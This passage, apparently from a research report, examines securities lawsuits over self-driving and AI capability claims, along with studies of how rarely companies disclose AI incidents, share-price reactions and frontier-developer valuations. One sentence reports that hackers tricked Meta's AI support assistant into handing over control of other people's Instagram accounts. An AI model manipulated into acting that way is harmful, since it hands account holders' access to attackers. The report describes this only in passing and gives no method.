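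The investors also argued that Musk needed a high Tesla share price to buy Twitter, according to *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told* (Eslinger, 2025). The court thought his need for cash was an innocent explanation for selling shares, and noted that he sold them after the alleged truth came out. It held that his financial motive was not enough to show scienter. Almost every executive benefits from a higher share price, so this kind of motive is weak evidence of fraud. A valuation that depends on capability claims may give managers a strong reason to conceal failures, but investors will probably lose if that motive is all they can prove.

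In January 2026 the same judges refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). Their decision isn't binding precedent, and it didn't resolve whether an earlier SEC settlement barred Tesla from using the safe harbor.

### Other cases against Tesla

In August 2025, soon after the first Robotaxi rides, another shareholder, Denise Morand, filed a proposed class action in Texas. She accused Tesla of concealing the robotaxis' risks to public safety, according to Outlook Business' *Shareholders Sue Tesla, Musk Over Alleged Misleading Robotaxi Promises*. She challenges Tesla's statements from April 22, 2025, that it was "laser-focused on bringing robotaxi to Austin in June" and that its approach would allow "scalable and safe deployment." According to Electrek, she contrasts those statements with reports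 from late June of robotaxis speeding, braking suddenly, driving over curbs and entering the wrong lanes.

These statements are hard to challenge. The rides did begin in June, and "scalable and safe deployment" is close to puffery. Problems in June don't prove that Tesla knew about them in April. Morand would have a stronger case with records of how the cars performed in Tesla's own tests before April, but investors normally can't demand such records at this stage.

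In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). The two cases differ in at least one important way, because the Ninth Circuit relied on Tesla's instructions to customers to stay attentive, and robotaxi passengers aren't supposed to drive. Tesla's request is the latest step in the timeline in Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*, which shows no ruling on it.

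Tesla's customers also had a setback on October 16, 2026, when an appeals court threw out the order that had let California buyers sue together over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Few people would sue individually over the price of a self-driving package.

Government investigators can demand documents that shareholders can't. In October 2023, Tesla disclosed in a quarterly filing that the Justice Department had sent it subpoenas seeking, among other things, documents about Autopilot and FSD. Its earlier filings had mentioned only "requests" (Fortune, 2023). Jacob Frenkel, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, told Fortune it was unclear whether those requests had included subpoenas. Tesla said that, as far as it knew, no agency had found any wrongdoing. The Justice Department and the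 SEC were still investigating Tesla's self-driving claims when the investors' suit failed a year later (Stempel, 2024).

### GM and Cruise

GM's shareholders did better than Tesla's because they had more evidence. They sued over what GM and Cruise had said about their self-driving technology since 2021, and over what Cruise told the press after its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar dismissed some claims and let others continue (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, FindLaw). She had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true at that stage, so the decision doesn't establish that anyone committed fraud.

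| Claim by GM or Cruise | Could shareholders sue? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | No | In context, this meant that no driver was in the car, which was true |
| The cars operated with "the human out of the loop" | No | Remote staff helped the cars, but shareholders didn't show that the executive who said this knew enough to make it fraud |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Yes, Cruise and two of its executives | The cars allegedly fell short of a technical standard, and the two executives received detailed reports about their problems |
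| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | No | The complaint had no comparable evidence about human drivers |
| Cruise could run a paying robotaxi business without more research | Yes, all defendants | The defendants objected too late |
| The car stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian | Yes, Cruise and its chief executive | The chief executive allegedly knew about the dragging and controlled what Cruise told the press |

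Under the Society of Automotive Engineers' definition, a Level 4 car must do all the driving in the conditions it was designed for. If it can't continue, it must bring itself to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The shareholders alleged that Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic, so employees had to fetch them, and that remote operators took over 2–4% of the time.

Pao and colleagues think that "fully driverless" and "Level 4" meant essentially the same thing, and that the "Level 4" claims survived because the judge found the technical term hard to evaluate. Judge Kumar's reasoning doesn't really support this. She found that the terms meant different things and compared the allegations with the standard in some detail. A simpler explanation is that "Level 4" has a definition that outsiders can check a car against. The plain phrase "the human out of the loop" was also specific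 enough to be plausibly false.

Investors' challenge to the "safer than a human driver" claim failed because they lacked data. A company that publishes little about its crashes and mileage can therefore make a favorable comparison that investors have trouble disproving.

The "commercialization statements" were claims about running a paying business. In October 2021, Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, told GM's investors that Cruise had left the research phase. His successor, Kyle Vogt, said in March 2022 that "there's basically zero incremental work to get to revenue." Kumar didn't decide whether these statements were false, because GM and Cruise hadn't contested the point in their opening briefs and so lost the right to do so at that stage.

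GM later got out of the case on a similar technicality. Its lawyers pointed out that the shareholders had agreed at a hearing to sue each defendant only over its own statements. The commercialization statements weren't GM's, so in February 2026 Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026). The "full dismissal" in that headline covers only the firm's own clients, and Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) also describes only GM and its executives as released. In May the shareholders asked the judge to certify a class, according to *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (Kim, 2026).

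Kumar's discussion of the crash is more relevant to whether valuations discourage disclosure. Cruise argued that what it told journalists had nothing to do with trading in GM's shares. Kumar disagreed, because analysts valuing GM would have considered news so central to Cruise's business. The shareholders said that Cruise's peak valuation was more than half of GM's market value. Kumar also thought it at least as likely as any innocent explanation that Cruise and Vogt had meant to hide the truth about the crash and its implications for Cruise's business and GM's growth. This is a judge's view of what the allegations suggest, but she went further than Quinn Emanuel did.

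Much of the evidence against Cruise came from its own disclosures. The shareholders used the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise had chosen to release, to argue that Vogt knew about the dragging. They also used his admission, weeks after the crash, that remote staff assisted the cars 2–4% of the time. A company's lawyers may conclude that candor after an accident is dangerous. But earlier disclosures helped Cruise. Kumar rejected most of the "fully driverless" claims partly because Cruise had described its remote operators in a safety report.

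### TuSimple, Nikola and "AI washing"

TuSimple agreed in 2024 to pay $189 million to settle its shareholders' lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. The shareholders had accused it of overstating the safety of its trucks and of concealing its ties to Hydron, a start-up with operations in China. Because the settlement covered both accusations, it is unclear how much of the $189 million was for the misleading account of the Tucson crash.

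The settlement is about 2% of TuSimple's $8.5 billion valuation when it went public. Suppose the concealed problems accounted for a tenth of that valuation, or $850 million. The settlement would then equal about 22% of the loss, and staying silent would have had a lower expected cost than disclosing unless the chance of discovery was above about 82%. An expensive investor lawsuit can therefore still leave disclosure costing more than silence.

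Companies and executives have had more legal trouble over false claims about what a product can already do. In 2018, Nikola, an electric truck company, released a video that appeared to show its prototype driving along a road. The truck was rolling downhill because it couldn't move under its own power. Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million to settle SEC fraud charges, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud. A judge sentenced Milton to four years in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in March 2025. Tesla's 2016 video was less fundamentally misleading, because the car did drive its pre-mapped route.

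AI washing means exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced AI-washing settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said it used its clients' data in its AI when it didn't. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had said its drive-through ordering product removed the need for human order takers, when people had to step in on most orders. Presto paid no penalty.

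These cases required little judgment about the future, because investigators could check whether a truck could move or who was taking the orders. Companies were also punished for exaggerating what a product could do, not for keeping quiet about harm. Enforcement against AI washing may therefore make capability claims more accurate without leading companies to disclose more about safety, except where a failure shows that the product doesn't work as described.

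Investors are filing more securities suits about AI. Pao and colleagues count seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first nine months of 2025.

### Arbitration and Texas's 3% rule

In September 2025 the SEC dropped its long-standing resistance to companies going public with rules that send shareholders' claims to arbitration. A company still has to adopt such a rule, and the law of the state where it is incorporated has to allow it. Arbitration is usually private, and companies often require each investor to bring a claim alone. Widespread use would reduce the penalty for concealment. It would also make concealment harder to detect, because court complaints are one way former employees' accounts become public.

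Texas has already restricted another kind of lawsuit, the derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually to make its directors or executives pay for harm they caused it. Boeing's shareholders brought one against its directors over their oversight of aircraft safety after two 737 Max crashes, and won a $237.5 million settlement in 2021. Texas now lets companies limit these suits to investors who own at least 3% of the shares. Tesla's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) lists about 3.76 billion shares, so an investor would need nearly 113 million. Only Musk meets that threshold, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026).

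Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed the derivative suits still pending there against Musk, because Tesla's shareholders had voted for such cases to go to Texas. Those suits predate the 3% rule, and law professors told Bloomberg Government that it was unclear whether a Texas court would apply it to them. The 3% rule doesn't apply to Rule 10b-5 class actions like Morand's, in which shareholders sue for their own losses. Its main effect on safety may be to protect directors who fail to investigate a problem, since they could face a derivative suit even if the company never misled investors.

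### What a company's lawyer might conclude

A lawyer reading these cases might tell a company to speak vaguely about its prospects, add broad warnings and say little about failures. Tesla and GitLab won with such language, while Cruise still faces claims over a technical term and a precise description of a crash. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, expect some to describe their AI more broadly and less precisely, which they call "unfortunate but foreseeable." They recommend precision and context instead.

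The cases support part of the cautious advice. A specific capability claim is riskier than a vague one because investors can check it. But disclosing a specific limitation often protects the company. Cruise's description of its remote operators helped defeat most of the investors' claims over "fully driverless", and Musk's admission that he still had to intervene helped Tesla. A broad warning may fail where a specific disclosure would succeed. Facebook's warning failed when investors alleged that the risk had already come true.

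This protection is most useful to companies that want to make strong claims about their products. A company that says its cars need no driver has a legal reason to explain how often remote staff help them, while one that makes vaguer claims has less to explain. The law therefore gives companies a reason to disclose limits on what they have claimed, but little reason to volunteer failures on subjects they haven't mentioned.

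Courts have good reasons to be lenient toward forecasts. Nobody knew in 2019 when cars would drive themselves, and an executive can be badly wrong without lying. If every missed deadline led to damages, companies might stop publishing forecasts, and investors would know less about their plans. Current shareholders, who may have done nothing wrong, also bear part of the damages a company pays to a class of shareholders. Musk missed his deadlines in public, so investors could trust his next one less.

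That defense is weaker when a company making a forecast knows of failures that bear on it. The forecast may be sincere, but investors would judge it differently if they knew how the latest tests had gone. *Omnicare* allows investors to sue over some omissions of this kind, but they first have to find out about the tests. GM's shareholders could point to internal safety assessments and monthly reports on remote operators that Vogt had received. Kumar said this was the main difference from Tesla's case, in which investors couldn't identify any document showing Musk that the software fell short of his claims.

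## How often do AI failures appear in company filings, and do share prices react?

Lawsuits cover only the statements that investors chose to challenge. For a broader view, two research teams compared public records of AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. They found that companies often warn about a type of failure but very rarely report a specific incident.

### Matching incidents to warnings

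Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents that three public databases recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had built or used the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, false information and lack of robustness. Language models did most of the sorting and agreed closely with a human on samples of 100.

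For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's risk factors already covered that type of risk. They then checked whether its next annual or quarterly report covered it, or whether the company had reported the incident in a Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between those reports. Only 1,901 incidents had filings both before and after them.

| Category | Risk type disclosed before? | Disclosed after? | Incidents | Example |
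|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had already listed "harmful content" as a risk of AI |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posted an unintelligible image by itself. Snap added a warning about AI ten weeks later |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems kept collecting data from users under 18. Meta's next annual report no longer had the relevant passage |
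| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | An Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers |

An incident counts as covered even if the filing only mentions that kind of harm in a list. After 45% of the covered incidents, the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and after another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about the risk. Across all 1,901 incidents, only 23 (1%) led to a revision that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. Companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) themselves.

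In April 2026, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in a January filing that its AI projects "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities." In its next quarterly report, 13 days after the attacks began, it changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" but didn't mention the attacks. Meta may not yet have understood what had happened, but investors would have learned almost nothing about the attacks from the new wording.

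Filings covered 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. System failures are the most likely to bear on companies' capability claims, so the hypothesis predicts that companies will be most reluctant to disclose them. But companies must include risk factors in their filings, and these only have to cover risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings mainly record the harms that could cost the company money.

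### Why fewer incidents are missed

The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The number missed barely changed, at about 25 to 35 a quarter, but the number disclosed rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70.

Companies' own failures explain little of this rise. The share of companies disclosing any harm from AI in their current risk factors rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. The researchers counted 972 times that a company began to disclose a type of risk, and 94% of them came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% came within a year of the company having an incident of that type. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that the SEC was also paying more attention to the subject and had asked for more company-specific AI risks.

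Warnings can become less informative as they become more common. Companies that warned about cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer one later. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings regardless of their risk.

### Tesla's standing warning

Tesla had already disclosed the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents. The figure was 44% at Alphabet, 41% at Meta, and 17% across the 137 companies outside the eight with the most disclosed incidents. Tesla disclosed the risk of drivers relying too much on its systems, and of the systems failing, as early as February 2016. Between 2016 and 2019, all 36 system failures that any company's filings covered were Tesla's.

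Tesla's warnings are also relatively concrete. In its February 2021 annual report, it acknowledged that its cars had been in accidents that killed or injured people and that it expected more such accidents. Alphabet mostly relied on a few general sentences about AI.

Tesla's share price depends unusually heavily on autonomy, yet Tesla had warned of the relevant type of risk before a larger share of its incidents than any of the other seven companies. Amazon and Apple, which have large businesses that don't depend on AI, had done so before only 8 of 150 incidents and 12 of 72, respectively. If general warnings are treated as disclosure, these figures count against the simple hypothesis that companies disclose less when their valuations depend more on capability claims.

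The law may explain much of this. A failure of self-driving software is plainly material to Tesla, while a punctured can of bear spray is not material to Amazon. Tesla also has a legal incentive to warn investors, because meaningful warnings bring its forecasts within the safe harbor. A capability-dependent valuation can therefore lead a company to publish more warnings. Tesla's incidents are also unusually alike, so one passage about crashes covers nearly all of them, while Alphabet needs to cover a search engine, a chatbot and driverless taxis.

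But a standing warning doesn't report a particular event, so Tesla could have published the same passage in 2021 whether its cars had crashed ten or a thousand times the year before. Investors already knew that cars crash, so the passage gave them little reason to change p, their estimate of the chance of success. A report that a particular version of the software had failed to detect a stopped truck might have changed p, but Tesla redacts that kind of detail from most of its crash reports.

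### Looking for particular incidents

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched company filings for mentions of 307 specific AI incidents. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, one of the three sources Allmendinger and colleagues used. They dated from 2019 to 2026 and involved 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

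Companies described four of the incidents specifically (1.3%) and disclosed a legal consequence of three more. The researchers couldn't identify the other 300 (97.7%) in the filings. For 278 of those, the company had included general language about the technology or the harm, but that language covered both in only 84 cases. The researchers also read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents and found no disclosures their search had missed.

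| Company | Incidents | Described, or disclosed through a legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 86 | 0 |
| Meta | 81 | 2 |
| Tesla | 36 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 0 |
| Amazon | 16 | 0 |
| General Motors | 14 | 3 |

The remaining disclosure came from Zillow, which reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. One of GM's three disclosures involved a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise. Most of the others concerned lawsuits or investigations, including Tesla's disclosure of proceedings involving NHTSA and the Justice Department. Companies seem to disclose an incident in their filings mainly when it has led to a cost or a legal case they would have to report anyway.

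Tesla had the highest rate of prior warning in one study and disclosed only one of 36 incidents in the other. GM's higher disclosure rate would fit the hypothesis, because self-driving was a smaller part of its value, but Alphabet and Microsoft also have large businesses that don't depend on a future capability, and they disclosed none. With seven disclosures in total, these differences could easily be due to chance. There are also too few disclosures to compare severity levels reliably. Companies disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, and the severe rate would have had to reach about 13% to give a good chance of detecting a difference.

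Chincholikar and Chawla found no increase over time in companies' disclosure of AI failures, even though companies have added many warnings about AI since 2022.

### Limits of the two studies

Both studies leave out private companies, including some that the hypothesis fits most directly. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic is also among the private companies with the most incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. Five companies account for 76% of the remaining incidents that the researchers could match.

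Matching by type also overstates how often companies that list many risks warned of their incidents, because some incidents will match a warning by chance. To measure this effect, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly exchanged the risk types of each company's incidents within a year. After the exchange, 54% of system failures matched an earlier warning, compared with 62% in the actual data. In a sample of incidents that matched a warning, nearly half of the matching passages described the harm only in general terms or for a different system.

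A more basic limitation is that the databases rely largely on news reports, so investors could already have heard about the incidents. A company conceals little and gains little by leaving a widely reported crash out of its annual report. Both studies miss the failures that a company would gain most from hiding, which are those that nobody outside it knows about. Chincholikar and Chawla also didn't search earnings calls, company websites or reports to regulators, where a company may have been more open.

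### How share prices react to AI failures

The pressure to conceal a failure depends on L, the value the company would lose by disclosing it. Researchers can estimate such losses with an event study, which measures how much a share price moves beyond what would be expected from the market's movement. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls 1% and the share falls 4% on the day of an incident, the abnormal return is −2.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days.

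Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Share prices fell more at small companies than at large ones, and more after recent failures than after older ones. Failures of accuracy reduced value the most, followed by those of safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly fits the split between present business and future capability, because an inaccurate system gives investors a direct reason to doubt what it can do.

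*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the largest estimate, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% for five US financial companies. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one or two large falls could account for most of the average. The companies with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so their shares may have fallen for other reasons.

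Research on cyberattacks suggests caution about such results. Early work by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, summarized in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024), measured returns over the three days centered on the news of a breach. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* used data from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for the rise in share price volatility around an incident and for the tendency of different companies' shares to move together. Without such corrections, researchers can mistake noise for a reaction. The AI studies, with 120 failures and five companies, are at least as vulnerable to this error.

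Share-price reactions are also hard to measure for AI companies because news about one often moves the shares of others. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives an example in which bad news at the chipmaker Intel raises the share price of its rival AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises, which makes Intel's fall look larger than it was. If a fatal robotaxi crash lowered the shares of every self-driving company, a comparison with the industry would instead hide most of the operator's loss.

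A 2026 study by Tianqi Jiang, Jordan Neyland, Zhao Wang and Fan Zhang, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had disclosed the AI risk beforehand. Investors may already have allowed for the risk. Company size may also explain the result, because large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft publish many of the warnings and a single incident matters less to a large company.

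The evidence on self-driving vehicles consists mostly of single cases. TuSimple's shares fell about 8% after the Wall Street Journal reported what had caused its truck to crash. Tesla's shares rose about 1% when a jury cleared Autopilot of blame for a death, according to Fortune (2023). In March 2018, Musk predicted that self-driving cars would be at least twice as safe as human drivers by the end of 2019. Tesla's shares rose 5.6% on the next trading day, while the Nasdaq index rose 0.4%. A columnist whose article is in the AI Incident Database attributed the rise in Tesla's shares to Musk's remarks, though other news could have contributed.

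Joseph Spak, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, called the first known death in a Tesla using Autopilot, in May 2016, more of a "headline risk" than a real one, Fortune (2016) reported. Tesla and Musk sold more than $2 billion of shares eleven days after the death and six weeks before the public learned of it, according to another article in Fortune (2016). If the news would have lowered the share price by 1%, the buyers overpaid by about $20 million. Tesla said it had told NHTSA about the crash immediately.

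### Are the losses large enough to matter?

In the earlier example, a failure cut the driverless-taxi company's share price by 3.2% and the office-software company's by 0.4%. TuSimple's 8% fall shows that shares in a company with little current business can drop by 3.2% or more. At a large, diversified company, most incidents probably cost too little for their effect on the share price to stand out from ordinary movements.

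A 1% fall in the taxi company's share price would cut its market value by $10 billion, more than 50 times TuSimple's settlement with its shareholders. So even a small expected fall can put pressure on managers, as long as the penalties remain small.

Managers may not expect a share price reaction, though, because a 1% effect is very hard to detect. If Tesla's abnormal returns over three days typically vary by about 5 percentage points in either direction, even an average over all 36 incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Nobody, including Tesla, could then tell an average fall of 1% from no fall.

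Price reactions also don't measure L exactly. When a newspaper reveals a failure, the fall in share price reflects both the failure and the expected cost of having concealed it, so TuSimple's shares might have fallen by less than 8% if it had disclosed promptly. But event studies leave out the failures that companies kept hidden, which may be the ones that would have cost them most.

### The missing comparison

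Nobody appears to have compared companies' disclosure rates by how much of their share price depends on a future capability. Allmendinger and colleagues compared disclosure rates across types of harm and individual companies, while Chincholikar and Chawla compared them by severity and by whether a company built or used the system. Song and colleagues compared price reactions, rather than disclosure rates, by company size. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest linking their incidents to share returns in future work, which would help measure L.

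A direct test would first estimate how much each company's valuation depends on capability claims, using data from before an incident so that the incident didn't affect the estimate. One method is to value the present business and subtract that value from the market price, although analysts would disagree about the result. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) offers another possible measure, AI beta, which is how strongly a company's share price responds to developments in AI. It is an imperfect substitute because a chipmaker can have a high AI beta from selling to AI developers, even if investors aren't relying on any capability claim of its own.

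Next, researchers would need a list of failures that doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish. Crash reports to NHTSA come close because companies must file them, although they can ask the agency to hide the details. For other AI systems, court records and leaks would give a partial list. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes an AI-incident section on Form 8-K. That would provide a more consistent list, but disclosures there would no longer be voluntary.

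Researchers would learn the most by comparing how often the same company discloses two kinds of failure. Suppose the taxi company voluntarily discloses 10% of its crashes and 40% of its leaks of billing addresses, while the software company voluntarily discloses 30% of its AI errors and 40% of its leaks. Both disclose a smaller share of the failures that bear on their capability claims, but the gap is 30 percentage points at the taxi company and 10 at the software company. A gap at both companies would support the hypothesis only if it were larger at the taxi company. Researchers could also track the gap at one company over time.

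Such a test couldn't rely on specific reports in securities filings, because they are too rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a disclosure rate of 2% from one of 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 incidents in each group, more than Allmendinger and colleagues could match in total. Redactions and company blog posts vary more, so a test based on them would need fewer incidents. The small number of companies would still be a problem, because even a thousand Tesla crashes, which would reveal a lot about Tesla's policy, would provide only one company's data on whether valuation affects disclosure.

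## How much of a frontier AI developer's value rests on capabilities it does not yet have?

Frontier AI developers are harder to compare with the driverless-taxi company than Tesla is. They have promised AI that will do the work of researchers, but they already sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year, so an investor could be paying for the promised AI or for the existing business.

### Prices and revenue

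Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They closed at $119.68 on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). That day ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's market value at nearly $2.2 trillion. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives a lower figure of $1.57 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares instead of 18 billion and so probably leaves out some classes of stock.

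OpenAI is still private. Its valuation was $852 billion when Anthropic first filed for its listing in June, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI has since had trouble raising another $20 billion, even after lowering its target valuation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | About $2,200 billion (December 2026) | $852 billion (by June 2026) |
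| Third-quarter revenue | About $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| That revenue times four | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Valuation divided by annualized revenue | 32 | 21 |

Anthropic's revenue figure comes from its amended S-1, which *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) covers through press reports. OpenAI's is derived from *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), which says that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. OpenAI prefers to give an annualized figure based on recent sales, which was about $50 billion at the end of November. On that basis, its valuation is 17 times revenue. The company declined to explain how it calculates the annualized figure, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

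A single valuation multiple would be of little use for judging SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, because SpaceX's price also covers rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service. SpaceX had about 13.6 billion shares in October 2026 (*Form 10-Q*, SpaceX, 2026), so it would be worth $1 trillion at a share price of about $74. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and overtook Starlink's. But some of it came from leasing computers, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) also mentions reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX can earn leasing revenue even if xAI's own models disappoint, as long as other companies' models are in demand.

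### Splitting Anthropic's price

In the formula V = B + pS, Anthropic's V is about $2,200 billion. B, the value of the present business, would be about $410 billion, or 19% of V, if revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the profit margin rose to 30%, and investors valued the business at 20 times its profit. With a 40% margin and a multiple of 30, B would be about $820 billion, or 37% of V. Anthropic's actual margin in the third quarter was about 11%, by its own adjusted accounting.

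The remaining 63–81% of the price depends on growth, but not all growth requires a new capability, since Anthropic could sell its existing models to more companies. Wall Street's August forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028 is nearly three times Anthropic's current rate, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase depends on better models.

Even if investors knew pS exactly, they couldn't work out p and S from it. If pS is $1,600 billion, investors may see a 50% chance of a capability worth $3,200 billion or an 80% chance of one worth $2,000 billion. News that lowers p by 0.02 would cost the company $64 billion in the first case and $40 billion in the second. In practice, investors are betting on a series of capabilities, each with its own probability and value.

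Large price movements give some indication of how much of a company's value depends on expectations. In late November, Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85, and by December 3 they had risen 62% from that low. This added more than $800 billion to the value of its 18 billion shares in less than two weeks. The business can't have changed that much in that time, so investors must have changed their minds about its future or about how much risk they would accept.

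### What investors think they are buying

PitchBook, which analyzes private companies, thought the most durable part of Anthropic's business was Claude Code, its tool for programmers. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, whereas the cost of switching to another supplier doesn't fade. Companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it would take more than choosing another model. On this view, a good part of Anthropic's value rests on a product it already has.

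Other observers put more weight on the company's lead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, a June 2026 preview, reported that some business customers were already looking at cheaper models. Axios expected most big investors to buy shares in all the leading AI companies instead of betting on one winner, though it thought momentum would still matter "at the margins".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making a future capability central to the business. He summarizes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using its models to build better models, and says the company would lose to its rivals if it failed. If he is right, the simple formula understates the risk, because it assumes that the company keeps B whether or not the promised capability arrives. If a rival closed the loop first, Anthropic would lose S and many of its present customers.

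### New models and the cost of delay

Models released in the previous six months brought in more than $13.6 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, over 80% of the total.

Delaying a release by a week would cost less than $1 billion, because most customers would keep using the older model. The 80% partly measures how quickly customers upgrade. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in sales. But if investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was losing its lead and marked the shares down by 1%, its owners would lose $22 billion.

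A serious failure in a safety test shortly before release is therefore expensive even if nobody outside the company hears about it, because fixing the problem takes time. The pressure to avoid delay could affect how thoroughly a developer tests, and what result it treats as a reason to wait, before it affects what the developer publishes. By PitchBook's estimate, six weeks is 12–23% of the half-life of a benchmark lead, which makes waiting look even more costly.

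Investors don't necessarily punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30 during a debate about its growth, spending and proposals to slow some AI development, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Technology shares had fallen in the preceding weeks, so the rise may have been mostly a recovery, but it still suggests that talk of slowing down doesn't always frighten shareholders.

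OpenAI's recent experience shows how a disappointing model can hurt revenue. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, when it released the popular GPT-6, and it expected an annualized rate of at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. In November it released GPT-6.2, which the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, an early tester, called almost unusable for really complex tasks. 虎嗅网 puts GPT-6.2's share of API spending at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. OpenAI's annualized revenue has stayed at about $50 billion for two months, about 20% below its internal expectations. Part of that period came before GPT-6.2's release, so the model can't be the whole explanation.

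### Promises of automated research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Musk's promises about robotaxis, the second goal has a date that outsiders can check, but it comes from a company that says it has just met its previous target. However, whether a system counts as an "intern" or a "researcher" is more open to interpretation than whether a car has nobody in the driver's seat.

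In an amendment to its S-1 on November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI dramatically accelerating progress, but it has given no date. It based this on internal measurements and on what it expected of its next models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It also disclosed that its research had previously sped up considerably without the company noticing at the time.

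Anthropic listed these statements as risk factors, but an investor could equally read them as good news. 凤凰网 notes that skeptics can point out that an S-1 also promotes the company. Anthropic's admission that it missed an earlier acceleration is harder to explain as promotion. With it, the company told investors that research is going fast, but also that its measurements of its own progress were inadequate.

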